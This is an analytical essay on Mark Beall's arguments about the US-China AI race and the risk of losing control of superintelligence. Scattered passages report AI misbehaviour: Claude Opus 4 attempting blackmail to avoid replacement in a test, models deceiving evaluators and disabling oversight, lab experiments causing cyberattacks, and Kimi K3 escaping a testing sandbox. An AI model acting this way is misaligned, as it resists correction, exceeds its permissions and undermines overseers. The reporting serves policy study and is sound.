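# Mark Beall on US-China AI competition and the risk of losing control of AI

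## The two AI races Beall distinguishes

Mark Beall is an American policy advocate and former Pentagon official who works on artificial intelligence and national security. He holds two positions that usually come from different people. He says the United States must beat China in commercial and military AI, and must also prevent anyone, including itself, from building AI that humans cannot control. Beall reconciles these positions by arguing that "the AI race" with China refers to two contests, only one of which can be won, and that America should try to win that one.

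Beall was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to his biography at the Institute for Security and Technology. He later ran Gladstone AI, a four-person firm (by GZERO Media's count) that briefed officials on AI safety. TIME reported that in October 2022, after briefings from Beall and his colleague Jeremie Harris, the State Department invited bids for a study of AI risk. Gladstone won the contract and produced the plan in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), dated 26 February 2024 and made public on 11 March. The three consulted more than two hundred people and called for interim safeguards and export controls, planning for AI emergencies, public money for safety research, a federal agency with the power to license AI development, and an international agency to check that countries followed the rules.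 The State Department did not endorse their views. Beall is now president of the AI Policy Network, which the AI Policy Institute describes as an advocacy and lobbying non-profit. Daniel Colson founded both organizations.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across most mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Beall has compared its advantage over people to people's advantage over snails. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their makers' intentions and people cannot reliably oversee, correct or stop them. Beall does not always distinguish AGI from ASI. In 2024 he and the Harrises defined AGI as a system that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain, which is close to superintelligence, and a year later he spoke of "artificial superintelligence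 or AGI itself."

Beall (2025) drew the distinction most fully in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk of 31 May published by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI. The first race is the competition with China for economic and military supremacy, a traditional great-power rivalry with new tools. The second is the race toward superintelligence, which Beall described as "humanity against time, against our own creations." He said that "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second," and warned that confusing the two would invite catastrophe.

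Less than four weeks later, on 25 June, he took the idea to Congress. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was holding *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing on why American AI must lead the CCP's. Beall testified beside Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by talking about the space race and a "new Cold War." The ranking Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a film clip, which he attributed to *The Matrix*, to illustrate a rogue AI army. In his written statement, on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall began by correcting the headlines. He wrote that America was in two AI races with China and that the one toward superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived."

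### Why the second race has no winner

Beall never sets the argument out in steps, but his texts supply most of them:

1. With present methods, nobody can build a very advanced AI system and reliably steer it.
2. A superintelligence that nobody can steer endangers everyone, including the people who built it.
3. So the first country to build one endangers itself along with the rest of the world.
4. To win a race is to end up with something worth having. A country in that position has nothing of the kind, and arriving first is no victory.

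Beall states the first premise in the FAR.AI talk. According to the transcript, he said that "neither Washington nor the United States" can build advanced systems "that we can reliably steer." (He presumably meant Washington and Beijing.) At the hearing, he said this was because developers grow AI systems rather than build them, and cannot open one up and reason about its details. He called the field alchemy. Clark described an experiment that morning in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. The result is evidence that developers do not fully control what they have made, but the test was deliberately extreme and cannot establish how well anyone will steer future systems.

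Beall limits his premise to the present. In the talk he refers to "current technological understanding," and in the written testimony he speaks of a nation that develops ASI "in today's environment." He also wants the government to fund research on making AI do what its makers intend, on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which suggests he thinks the problem can be solved. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the slogan "cannot be won," and more defensible. It means that nobody can win the race by running it now, before anyone has solved that problem.

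Beall's second premise needs more support than he gives it, because a system that nobody can steer would not necessarily do anything terrible. He mostly appeals to authority, citing Nobel laureates, public statements by laboratory leaders, and reports that the people building these systems are buying remote bunkers. The reports of bunkers are evidence at most that some of those people are afraid. An explanation of why such a system would cause harm would be better support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) contains one, from a roundtable that the federation held at the US Capitol in September 2025. Several speakers there warned that a system optimized to reach its goals in a competitive environment might deceive people or avoid shutdown if doing so helped it keep operating. Beall's picture of a machine that no army can defeat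 once it has escaped combines this behavior with intelligence far beyond that of humans.

The argument does not require certainty about this, only a large enough probability of disaster. But a determined racer will dispute that the probability is large enough. At the hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres said that the first country to reach ASI would probably emerge as the superpower of the century. Someone who agrees with Torres and puts the chance of losing control at a few percent may think the risk worth taking, especially if a rival seems ready to take it anyway. Beall's disagreement with the racers comes down to how likely disaster is, but he gives no probability, and rhetoric about survival cannot replace one.

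Others reach his fourth step by different arguments. In *Contain and verify*, a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team argues that even if the United States reaches AGI first, and safely, the endgame remains complicated. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contains the objection that AI development has no finish line, because competitors can and will replicate AGI, much as America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Both points support Beall against anyone who expects the winner to gain a permanent advantage. The second also counts against him, however, because if no single threshold confers overwhelming power, the sudden escape he fears looks less likely.

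Beall's spoken testimony to the committee was milder than his written statement. He had written that it is "not hyperbole" to speak of a possible existential crisis, but he told the committee that it "might not be hyperbole" to speak of a crisis. He also left out the line about a race that cannot be won, and promised to close with steps "to assure American victory."

### Whether the two races come apart

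The two races rely on the same chips, companies and models, as Beall recognizes. He told the committee that competition in AI "really is fundamentally a competition for computational resources." The firms that buy those resources, sell AI to businesses and work with the government are also trying to build AGI; he and the Harrises had noted in 2024 that all the leading laboratories openly said so. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the Capitol roundtable held that loss of control arises from the same properties that make advanced AI valuable, which are its growing capability, generality and autonomy. For example, an AI agent that can work for weeks without supervision is worth more than one that needs checking every hour, but it is also harder to catch when it goes wrong. If that is right, much of what America spends on the first race also advances it in the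 second.

Beall's texts contain two replies. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked him for a red line, he named automated AI research, the point at which a system can "build itself and build its successors," and said the danger starts there. The boundary between the races would then depend on what a system can do, and it would not matter that both races use the same hardware. Much of what Beall wants from the first race, such as giving AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts or exporting American systems to allies, does not require crossing that line.

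Beall made the other reply almost in passing. He told Representative Darin LaHood that the race with China depends on the two countries' relative speed, not their absolute speed. The danger in the second race depends on how far the technology has advanced, regardless of who is ahead. A country could therefore protect its lead by slowing its rival down, without hurrying toward superintelligence itself. Beall did not draw that conclusion, saying "We can still accelerate" and slow China down as well.

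These replies show that the races differ in what counts as success, but not that a government could run one without the other. Participants in the roundtable expected the critical abilities to arrive piecemeal and unevenly, and automated research surely comes in degrees. A laboratory may let its models do the coding, then run the experiments, then choose them, with no obvious point at which to stop. Beall has put his red line in a sensible place, but work near that line advances both races. A company close to it will have a motive to cross, because faster research brings a commercial advantage too.

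The historian Niall Ferguson also counts two AI races in a working paper for the Hoover Institution (Ferguson, 2026), but one of his is between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Beall's race of "humanity against time" doesn't identify any competitors. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris and colleagues traced much of the danger to competition among the leading laboratories, which pushed them to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety. The 2025 speeches leave out this useful point.

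### Whether China is in the second race

Krishnamoorthi told the hearing that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. Beall's own evidence came from Xi Jinping's New Year address in 2018, which he watched from his Pentagon office. He noticed a copy of *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's book about machine learning, on the bookshelf behind Xi. One can infer from this that Beijing took AI seriously, but not that it planned to build superintelligence.

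Specialists have since argued that no such plan guides Chinese policy. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the same select committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to make use of AI, not to achieve AGI. A month earlier, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he had made the wider case that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese firms compete in other areas. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Participants in the Capitol roundtable had heard much the same about Beijing's "AI Plus" strategy for spreading AI through existing industries. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl denies that the two countries are converging on one path to AI leadership.

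The case is good but has two weaknesses. First, Brookings attributes the Chinese approach to both policy and constraints on industry, and a firm that pursues efficiency because it lacks computing power may change its approach once it has more. Second, the Asia Society estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, down from an earlier estimate of twelve to fourteen. A country that close to the frontier could develop dangerous systems without adopting superintelligence as a national goal.

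Beall can reply that his second race never depended on China, since he warns about "any nation" that develops ASI. On his premises, an American superintelligence that nobody can steer is as deadly as a Chinese one. That reply seems right, but he told Congress that the United States is in two races *with China*. If Chan is right about Beijing, the second is for now largely a race among American companies, and the first place to slow it down would be in the United States. *Defense in Depth*, which Beall co-wrote in 2024, already took this approach, putting American safeguards and an American regulator first and extending them abroad afterwards.

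### Hostile users and American leadership

The harms Beall lists don't fit his conclusion well. He told the committee that superintelligent systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" could destroy electrical grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. "In the wrong hands" describes weaponization, the deliberate use of AI by people to cause serious harm. A hostile government or a terrorist group could want any of these outcomes, and the AI it used would not have to escape human control to cause them.

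This matters because the two dangers call for different policies. If nobody can steer the AI, no country should build it, but if an enemy could steer it well enough to attack, there is an obvious case for building it first. The second danger also partly conflicts with the first premise of the argument. An enemy who could reliably direct a superintelligence against the American grid would have solved the steering problem, and the race would then have a winner, though he might also do plenty of harm with a system he only half controlled. Beall's remark that ASI would be particularly dangerous from a hostile nation has the same problem, since the builder's intentions matter little if the builder is not in control.

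Elsewhere Beall is more careful. *Defense in Depth* treats weaponization and loss of control as separate risks that both grow as the technology spreads, and at the hearing he asked Congress for a classified program to test AI systems for each. He also separates them in the FAR.AI talk, where he first describes novel bioweapons, cyberweapons and drone strikes on government leaders, and then asks the audience to imagine a system with the same capabilities pursuing goals that nobody gave it. Read this way, the list shows what such a system could do, whether or not a person directs it. The argument that nobody can win depends only on the case in which no person directs the system.

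At the end of the same talk, Beall calls for "American AGI leadership," which he says would ensure that the technology reflects American founding principles rather than authoritarian control when it emerges. A few minutes earlier, he had said that nobody can reliably steer such systems and that the AGI race "cannot be won with China." But nobody could make the technology reflect those principles without being able to steer it. Because Beall uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably in the talk, this looks like a plain contradiction.

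By the hearing, Beall had changed a word. In his written testimony, he says nobody can win the *superintelligence* race, which leaves room for America to lead in everything short of superintelligence. He also asks the country to recognize the potential for catastrophe and "lead the effort to prevent it," a kind of leadership compatible with an unwinnable race. A third reading, suggested by his call for research on a Manhattan Project scale, would make American leadership conditional on solving the steering problem first. Any of these readings would make his position consistent, but he does not choose between them, and in practice the competitive meaning tends to dominate. At a meeting of lawmakers about their fears of AI, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* from Rep. Min's office, Beall warned of America losing its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national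 security concerns.

### How the distinction went over

Commentators who worry about superintelligence welcomed the testimony. Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. He recast Beall's two races as two "interlocking challenges," commercial competition and existential safety, and added mass unemployment as a third. The third challenge also came from Beall, who had told Representative Ro Khanna that people might become "not just unemployed" but "unemployable."

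Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quoted Wildeford's two-race framing in *Congress Asks Better Questions* and said he liked it "a lot," because many people see only the first race or pretend that only the first exists. He called the second "the race that counts" and wrote that by default everyone loses it, even if America arrives first. He objected that Beall had taken up the fashionable talk of exporting an "American AI tech stack" despite his emphasis on superintelligence. Mowshowitz thought Washington's fixation on market share made no sense even as a way to win the first race.

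The distinction was partly lost at the hearing. Representative Dusty Johnson understood Beall to mean that losing "this race" could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had said that a crisis might follow if any nation *developed* superintelligence. He answered Johnson's question about the location of data centers but did not correct the summary. Moran asked which red line the Chinese must not cross. Representative Jill Tokuda addressed the second race directly, asking whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own," could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she requested the answer in writing.

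## Competing with China while guarding against loss of control

Many lawmakers care about the first race and hardly notice the second, so Beall presents safety as part of national defense. In the FAR.AI talk, he listed ensuring that AI systems "do what we intend, and not what we fear" alongside missile defense and a hardened power grid, and called it perhaps the most critical defensive technology of all. This gives lawmakers who only want to beat China a reason to fund safety work, because a country that cannot control its own AI is badly defended. Beall groups his proposals under the headings "protect," "promote" and "prepare."

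### Protect, promote, prepare

Most of the measures Beall puts under "protect" would keep American technology from China. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 chips, worth about $2 billion, there in 2024. He supported the Chip Security Act, which would require chip designers to make their products trackable after sale. Chinese companies can also use cloud services to rent time on chips they are not allowed to buy, which the Remote Access Security Act would block. Beall called this bill one of the two most urgent things Congress could take up.

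The other was open weights, the published numerical parameters of a model, which anyone can download and run. Beall pointed out that publishing them defeats the purpose of chip controls, since a Chinese laboratory can run an American model on whatever chips it has. He wants a capability threshold above which nobody may publish weights, but he has not said what it should be. Since then, strong open models have increasingly come from China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network that had no active defenders. An American threshold would not prevent the publication of such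 a model's weights unless Beijing set one too.

"Protect" also covers Beall's proposed Manhattan Project for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what its makers intend. It would fund ways to see what goes on inside a model and shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman system could not override. He gives no budget. He left the proposal out of both the written statement on file with the U.S. House of Representatives and his spoken testimony, where "protect" means only protecting American technology from China. The omission is surprising because Congress would have to pay for the research, and it is the only item in his program that could make superintelligence safe to build.

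Under "promote," Beall wants a military "twice as lethal at half the cost" and an end to the bureaucracy that keeps AI from soldiers and intelligence analysts. He calls for deregulation, for new power plants to meet a shortage that he put at 64 gigawatts by 2030, and for exports of American chips, models and cloud services before allies have to choose Chinese ones. He thought the United States might need twenty more deals like its controversial agreement with the United Arab Emirates, given the right security. But chips are easier to divert when they are in more countries, so this part of the program makes the first part harder to carry out. To address this, Beall proposes tracking chips and monitoring who controls each foreign data center.

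"Prepare" contains most of the safety measures that Beall took to Congress. He asked for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponization, so that lawmakers could base their decisions on data. The written statement includes only the diplomacy. In the talk he also wanted "radical transparency" between the laboratories and the government, and early warning of foreign AGI programs. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a method that might help. Steven Kelly's colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology have adapted the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of an attack, to catch signs of losing control before they become a crisis.

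Beall's most drastic contingency is nationalization, which he raised at FAR.AI while saying that people on "the libertarian side of the aisle," himself included, would hate to contemplate it. If AGI development threatened the constitutional order, or gave somebody enough power to upset its checks and balances, he said the government might have to take over through a Manhattan-scale project that allies could buy into. This would address the danger of private power more than that of runaway AI. A government laboratory that raced ahead with systems it could not steer would be as dangerous as a company that did so, and putting a president in sole charge of AGI would be unlikely to preserve checks and balances. Nationalization could reduce the risk of losing control if it ended the rivalry between American laboratories and the government then chose to go slower, but Beall does not make that case.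 He does not mention nationalization in his testimony or his 2026 op-ed.

### Whether safety costs America its lead

One objection is that testing takes time and China will use that time to catch up. Beall's answer is what he told Representative LaHood, that Washington can "maintain that delta," meaning the gap between the two countries, if it also slows China down. This argument matters most if guardrails do slow American developers down.

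To see how much the argument proves, suppose hypothetically that the United States leads China by nine months, that guardrails delay American developers once, by three months, and that new controls set China back by either two months or four.

| What the new controls cost China | US lead without guardrails | US lead with guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 6 months |
| Two months | 11 months | 8 months |
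| Four months | 13 months | 10 months |

For Beall to be right, the controls must delay China at least as much as the guardrails delay America. If the controls delay China by four months, America adds its guardrails and ends up with a slightly longer lead than it started with. If they delay China by only two, the lead shrinks to eight months.

But guardrails shorten America's lead by three months in every row of the table, so someone who wants the largest possible lead could favor imposing the controls and skipping the guardrails, which would give a lead of thirteen months instead of ten. The comparison of relative speed shows only that America may be able to adopt guardrails and stay ahead. Beall would still have to argue that a lower chance of disaster is worth more than the extra three months. That seems plausible to anyone who accepts his account of the second race, but he never says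 how long a lead America needs.

The example also assumes that both delays happen once and at the same time. Beall told the committee that export controls always have a "lagging effect." Washington introduced its chip controls in 2022 and took a long time to enforce them. Guardrails would slow American companies immediately, and might do so repeatedly if each new generation of models needed testing. If American companies lost three months every year and China lost four months only once, the nine-month lead would be gone in the fifth year.

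Chinese copying of American models shifts the calculation in Beall's favor. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told the select committee that Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic had reported 16 million exchanges for this purpose through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Chinese developers rely mostly on distillation, an American delay would delay them too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Guardrails would then shorten the lead by less than the table implies. But chip controls would also do less to lengthen it, and the government would do better to help companies stop the copying. Mahmood argued that only distillation would produce such a consistent gap, but he conceded that it is hard to estimate how much it speeds China up.

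### How large the lead is

Nine months is near the top of recent estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months, which is wide for one that Mahmood calls consistent. In April 2026, the American testing body CAISI estimated that a newer Chinese model was about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Asia Society estimated only two to three months.

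Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) then reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. A week later, the government testers found that it was far behind American models at hacking. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never developed an attack that could take full control of the target, while the American models did so for about twenty. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes British findings that two earlier Chinese open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

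The latest reports disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had reached the level of one American model within 93 days, though it was still well short of the best. America probably leads by several months overall, and by more in some abilities than in others. If the lead is three months, a three-month safety delay would use it up before any new controls had begun to work. Beall told the FAR.AI audience in 2025 that Chinese models matched American ones from a few months before. That was more accurate than his preceding claim that China had "erased our lead," which would have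 left no lead to maintain.

The effect of export controls is harder to establish. The Asia Society notes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening them, which counts against Beall's confidence, although it might have narrowed faster without them. Ahmed lists them among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Beall wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that export controls came first among his hosts' complaints when he visited China in 2026. So the controls probably hurt, but we can't tell from complaints how many months the controls set China back, and the argument depends on that number. Beall himself had doubts in 2025, when he called export controls "perhaps late to need."

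### Accidents, guardrails and the states

Beall's second answer to the objection is that guardrails save time in the long run. He told the committee that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident, that regulators then overreacted, and that the country now lacks nuclear power its data centers could use. He argued that "smart guardrails" today could prevent the same thing from happening with AI. Fox Business highlighted this part of his testimony in *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, and Clark made much the same point about regulation after an accident.

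Beall's history is doubtful. He presumably meant the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but the federal government had been licensing commercial reactors since the 1950s, so the industry was already regulated. Still, a frightening accident can lead to worse rules than legislators would write in calmer times, which gives a company that cares only about growth a good reason to accept some regulation. This argument does not address the danger that worries Beall most, because regulators can overreact to an accident only if they are still in charge afterward.

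Beall wants the guardrails to be federal. When Representative LaHood asked about proposals to stop states from regulating AI, Beall called it "a really tough question." He said thousands of state laws would slow American companies down, but the public wanted protection. Ideally, Congress would pass federal guardrails together with preemption, which means federal law would override state laws. Preemption alone would leave companies with fewer rules than they have now, and Beall did not say whether he would accept it. Clark was clearer, telling the committee that states should keep the option to act if there is no federal framework.

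### What happens at the red line

In answer to a question from Representative Moran about the Chinese, Beall drew a red line at automated AI research. A red line normally means stopping, but Beall said only that the government must get involved in testing and evaluation at that point, and must acquire enough expertise to understand what is happening and advise Congress. He does not say in any of his texts from 2025 and 2026 that development must then stop, or who would have the authority to stop it. The plan he co-wrote in 2024 went further, because it called for an agency that would license AI development and could therefore refuse a license. Testing American models also would not prevent a Chinese laboratory from crossing the line.

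Measurement is a sensible place to begin, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing when someone has reached it. But Beall expects events to move "with stunning velocity" once AGI arrives, and if he is right, a government that waits until the red line to start building expertise will be too late. The testers need to be in place well before then, with some idea of what they will recommend.

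Clark, whom Moran asked first, did address the Chinese side. He wanted the intelligence agencies to find out how advanced Chinese systems are and whether they can do AI research. Washington would then know when a Chinese laboratory had reached the line, but not how to keep it from going further. Clark also said the line matters at home because nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people.

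### Models that attacked real systems

In 2025, Beall's claim that developers cannot reliably steer their systems rested largely on expert warnings and staged experiments. Better evidence came in the summer of 2026. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. They blame testing procedures too weak to prevent foreseeable harm and, more fundamentally, the unsolved problem of making models do what people intend. They also cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of experiments going wrong.

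These cases support the premise that developers cannot yet rely on their models to behave as intended. They do not show systems escaping from people who were trying to stop them, and badly designed experiments were part of the cause. But developers do not have much control if staying safe depends on designing every experiment well.

Beall had made a stronger claim in his op-ed that May. He wrote that American laboratories' own evaluations showed models trying to deceive evaluators and disable oversight, and that such behavior was starting to appear in systems already in use. He gave no examples from systems in use, and the summer's incidents are not examples either, because they happened during development and testing.

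Such damage from testing is a problem for Beall too, since his program would consist of tests. Measuring how much damage a model can do often means switching off its safeguards, as the government testers did with the American models they compared with Kimi K3. A classified program would need strict rules for isolating the models it tested, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice if those rules were poor. MacCarthy and Beier conclude more broadly that the law should cover AI development itself, since the models that did the damage had not yet been released. Automated research would also begin inside a laboratory, so a program that tested only finished products could miss the red line.

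### Whether deregulation leaves room for testing

Beall asks Congress for "deregulation and acceleration" and for tests of whether AI can escape control. The two requests are compatible if deregulation means removing obstacles to power plants and military purchasing, his usual examples, since the government can do that and still restrict the release of dangerous models. On that reading, his program contains a good deal of new regulation, such as requirements that cloud companies check their customers, limits on open weights, and security rules for the leading laboratories.

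Acceleration is harder to reconcile with guarding against loss of control. In his written testimony, Beall said that steps which had taken the military years or months "must take days," which leaves little time to find out how a system fails. In his 2026 op-ed, he says that America should compete "without restraint" on models, chips and market share, while coordinating with China on runaway AI. But he thinks the danger of runaway AI comes from more capable models. To be consistent, he would have to exempt the models nearest the red line from the unrestrained competition, and those are the ones companies most want to build.

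Much also depends on whether the tests would be compulsory and what would happen if a model failed. A voluntary program without consequences would be compatible with almost any amount of deregulation, but companies could ignore it. If the government could hold back a model that failed, this would be very strict regulation, and it would sometimes slow America down, despite Beall's promise to keep its speed. He has not said what should happen to a model that fails.

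## What Beall would negotiate with China

Beall also wants the United States to talk to China, because testing American models would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a system that nobody can control. Over a year, he reduced his request from a treaty to one sentence in a joint statement, and he became more impatient for talks to begin.

### From a grand bargain to a competition floor

In May 2025, Beall told the FAR.AI audience that "we probably need a grand bargain with the Chinese," and called this an unthinkable truth. He added, "We need an AGI treaty that channels competition away from mutual destruction." He thought President Trump might be uniquely placed to conclude one. He did not say what either country would give up.

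Beall was more tentative in his written statement for the June hearing. He wrote that America "may need" the treaty and should be "open to a narrow bilateral dialogue with China on superintelligence." If the two sides could arrange "appropriate verification measures," meaning ways to check each other's compliance, "then maybe there could be a deal."

When he spoke to the House Select Committee on the CCP that day, Beall said that if "very powerful and uncontrollable AI systems" appeared imminent, "we must consider a narrow dialogue with China" about reducing the risks. He did not mention a treaty. He now put verification before talks as well as before a deal, saying that if Americans could work out how to verify, "there could be room for a discussion" of guardrails. But the two countries would have to talk to work out how to verify anything. And a government that waits until uncontrollable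 systems are imminent may not have time to negotiate.

Later in the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton asked how to reach something like a Geneva Convention for the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken thought the world was very far from one. Beall named three areas where the United States "must have clarity on what it wants." One was strategic stability, since a data center full of artificial geniuses might invent missiles or missile defenses that upset the military balance. Another was lethal autonomy, meaning weapons that can kill without a human decision. The Pentagon had written its own rules for these in 2012. The last was superintelligence. This is the fullest agenda Beall has given, but he described the dangers in each area, not the terms America should seek, and by then Moulton's time had run out.

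Townhall published the fourth version on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. Beall now called himself "a skeptic of broad cooperation with China" and wrote that "cooperation on AI is not the goal." He wanted "a competition floor," with unrestrained competition above it and narrow coordination below. He no longer mentioned a treaty or verification. Instead of waiting until uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, he wanted the two presidents to act at that week's summit. He also added weaponization to the agenda, alongside loss of control.

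In all four versions, America keeps trying to beat China commercially and militarily, and talks to it because some dangers threaten both countries. Beall was addressing technologists and officials at an AI safety event, a committee created to compete with the Chinese Communist Party, and the readers of a conservative website, so it is impossible to tell from the wording alone how much his views changed.

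### What he heard in Shanghai and Beijing

Shortly before the summit, Beall went to China with Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had twice served on the National Security Council staff, and Karson Elmgren, who studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Kelly and colleagues write that they arrived in Shanghai on 22 April 2026 and left Beijing six days later. They did not represent the government. They spoke about loss of control at Fudan University's Shanghai Forum and the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and held private meetings.

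Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. Elmgren explained how people might supervise systems too complex to follow unaided by layering monitors, studying what happens inside models and using other AI. Kelly presented his institute's method for spotting the warning signs of lost control. The three returned convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue, and wrote that "common cause" on shared risks was a strategic choice, not a concession. They published this on 13 May, one day before Beall wrote that cooperation was not the goal. The two statements are compatible if the common cause is narrow enough, but each alone gives a very different impression of what he wants.

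In the op-ed, Beall says he met Party advisers, AI lab directors and national security strategists who knew American policy well enough to name bills by their sponsors. After complaining about export controls, limits on renting chips remotely and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, they asked to talk about "managed risk" instead of competition. He concluded that Trump's approach was working. Perhaps it was, but people under sanctions have a reason to change the subject whether or not they worry about AI. Conferences with foreign guests also attract people who favor dialogue.

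Chinese official documents are better evidence that the worry is real. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces it to a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator. According to the framework, future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 edition made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. In June 2025, nine months after the first framework came out, Mahnken told the House committee that he suspected "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks was going on in China.

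In a less successful exchange in Beijing, Beall remarked that the two superpowers had needed over ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to work out how to coordinate on nuclear weapons. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall opens the op-ed with this reply but does not answer it.

He could have answered this, because his account of the history was too gloomy. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the crisis. Both measures served Soviet interests regardless of how the Cold War would end, and arms control hardly caused the Soviet collapse. Still, the competition floor is vulnerable to the retort, because a Chinese official who reads that America intends to win everything above the floor may suspect that the floor is meant to keep China quiet while it loses.

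### How the floor would work

Beall puts chips, models, market share and technical standards above the floor. In those areas, he says, America "accelerates as hard as it can," tightens export controls and leaves Pax Silica, its partnership with allies on the chip supply chain, untouched. He puts weaponization and runaway AI below the floor, calling them "the narrow category of risk that does not respect borders." His example of weaponization was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find unpatched flaws in every major operating system. Anthropic had given it only a limited release that April.

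Mythos falls on both sides of the line because it is both an American lead and a danger, so the floor separates risks rather than technologies. Unrestrained competition on models rules out limits on their capability, but the two countries can still coordinate on how each tests and secures its models, and on warning each other when something goes wrong. That would be useful, but it is much less than the AGI treaty Beall wanted in 2025, which could in principle have stopped the race he says cannot be won. The floor as he describes it could not stop that race, though he also asks for a lasting framework on runaway risk, and negotiators might write limits on models into that framework.

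Beall thinks "mutual threat" can substitute for trust. He argues that a dangerous system from a Chinese company increases the risk to Beijing, just as one from an American company does to Washington, so each government has its own reason to prevent it. This comes close to answering Representative Tokuda, who had asked in 2025 whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order." The published transcript contains no reply. Her question has since become less hypothetical. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in which the British AI Security Institute was testing it. Clark had warned the committee that Americans would learn of such behavior in American models, because companies publish it, but might not in Chinese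 ones.

A threat to both countries can support some kinds of cooperation better than others. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent and it started breaking into American networks, Beijing would have a strong reason to tell Washington quickly, before anyone mistook the intrusion for an attack. Governments do hide embarrassing accidents, but disclosing this one would serve Beijing's interests, and neither side would need to trust the other much. A promise by both countries to hold back models that can design their own successors would be harder to keep. Both would be safer if both complied, but a government that thought it could manage the danger would gain by going ahead in secret while its rival waited, and each would know this about the other. Fear of the technology would not be enough to make them comply, because each side would also fear being the only one to stop.

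Unofficial talks fit this pattern. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University on AI and national security through tense periods. This supports Beall on whether the two sides can keep talking, but such talks do not require either government to give anything up.

As a first step, Beall wanted the summit to produce "a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk," and each side to designate an official with the power to build the mechanisms for coordination.

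### Geneva and the problem of leverage

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Beall says the meeting "produced nothing because there was no leverage." Both his claim that it produced nothing and his explanation for why are doubtful.

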